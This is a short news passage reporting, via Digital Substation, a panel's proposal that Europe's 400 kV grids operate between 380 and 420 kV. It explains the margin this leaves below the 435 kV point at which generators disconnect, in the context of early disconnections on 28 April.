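Digital Substation also reports that the panel wants all of Europe's 400 kV networks to operate between 380 and 420 kV. Generators are allowed to disconnect at 435 kV, so a limit of 420 kV would leave a margin of at least 15 kV, whatever made the voltage rise. The margin would be smaller for any generator set to disconnect too early, as some did on 28 April.
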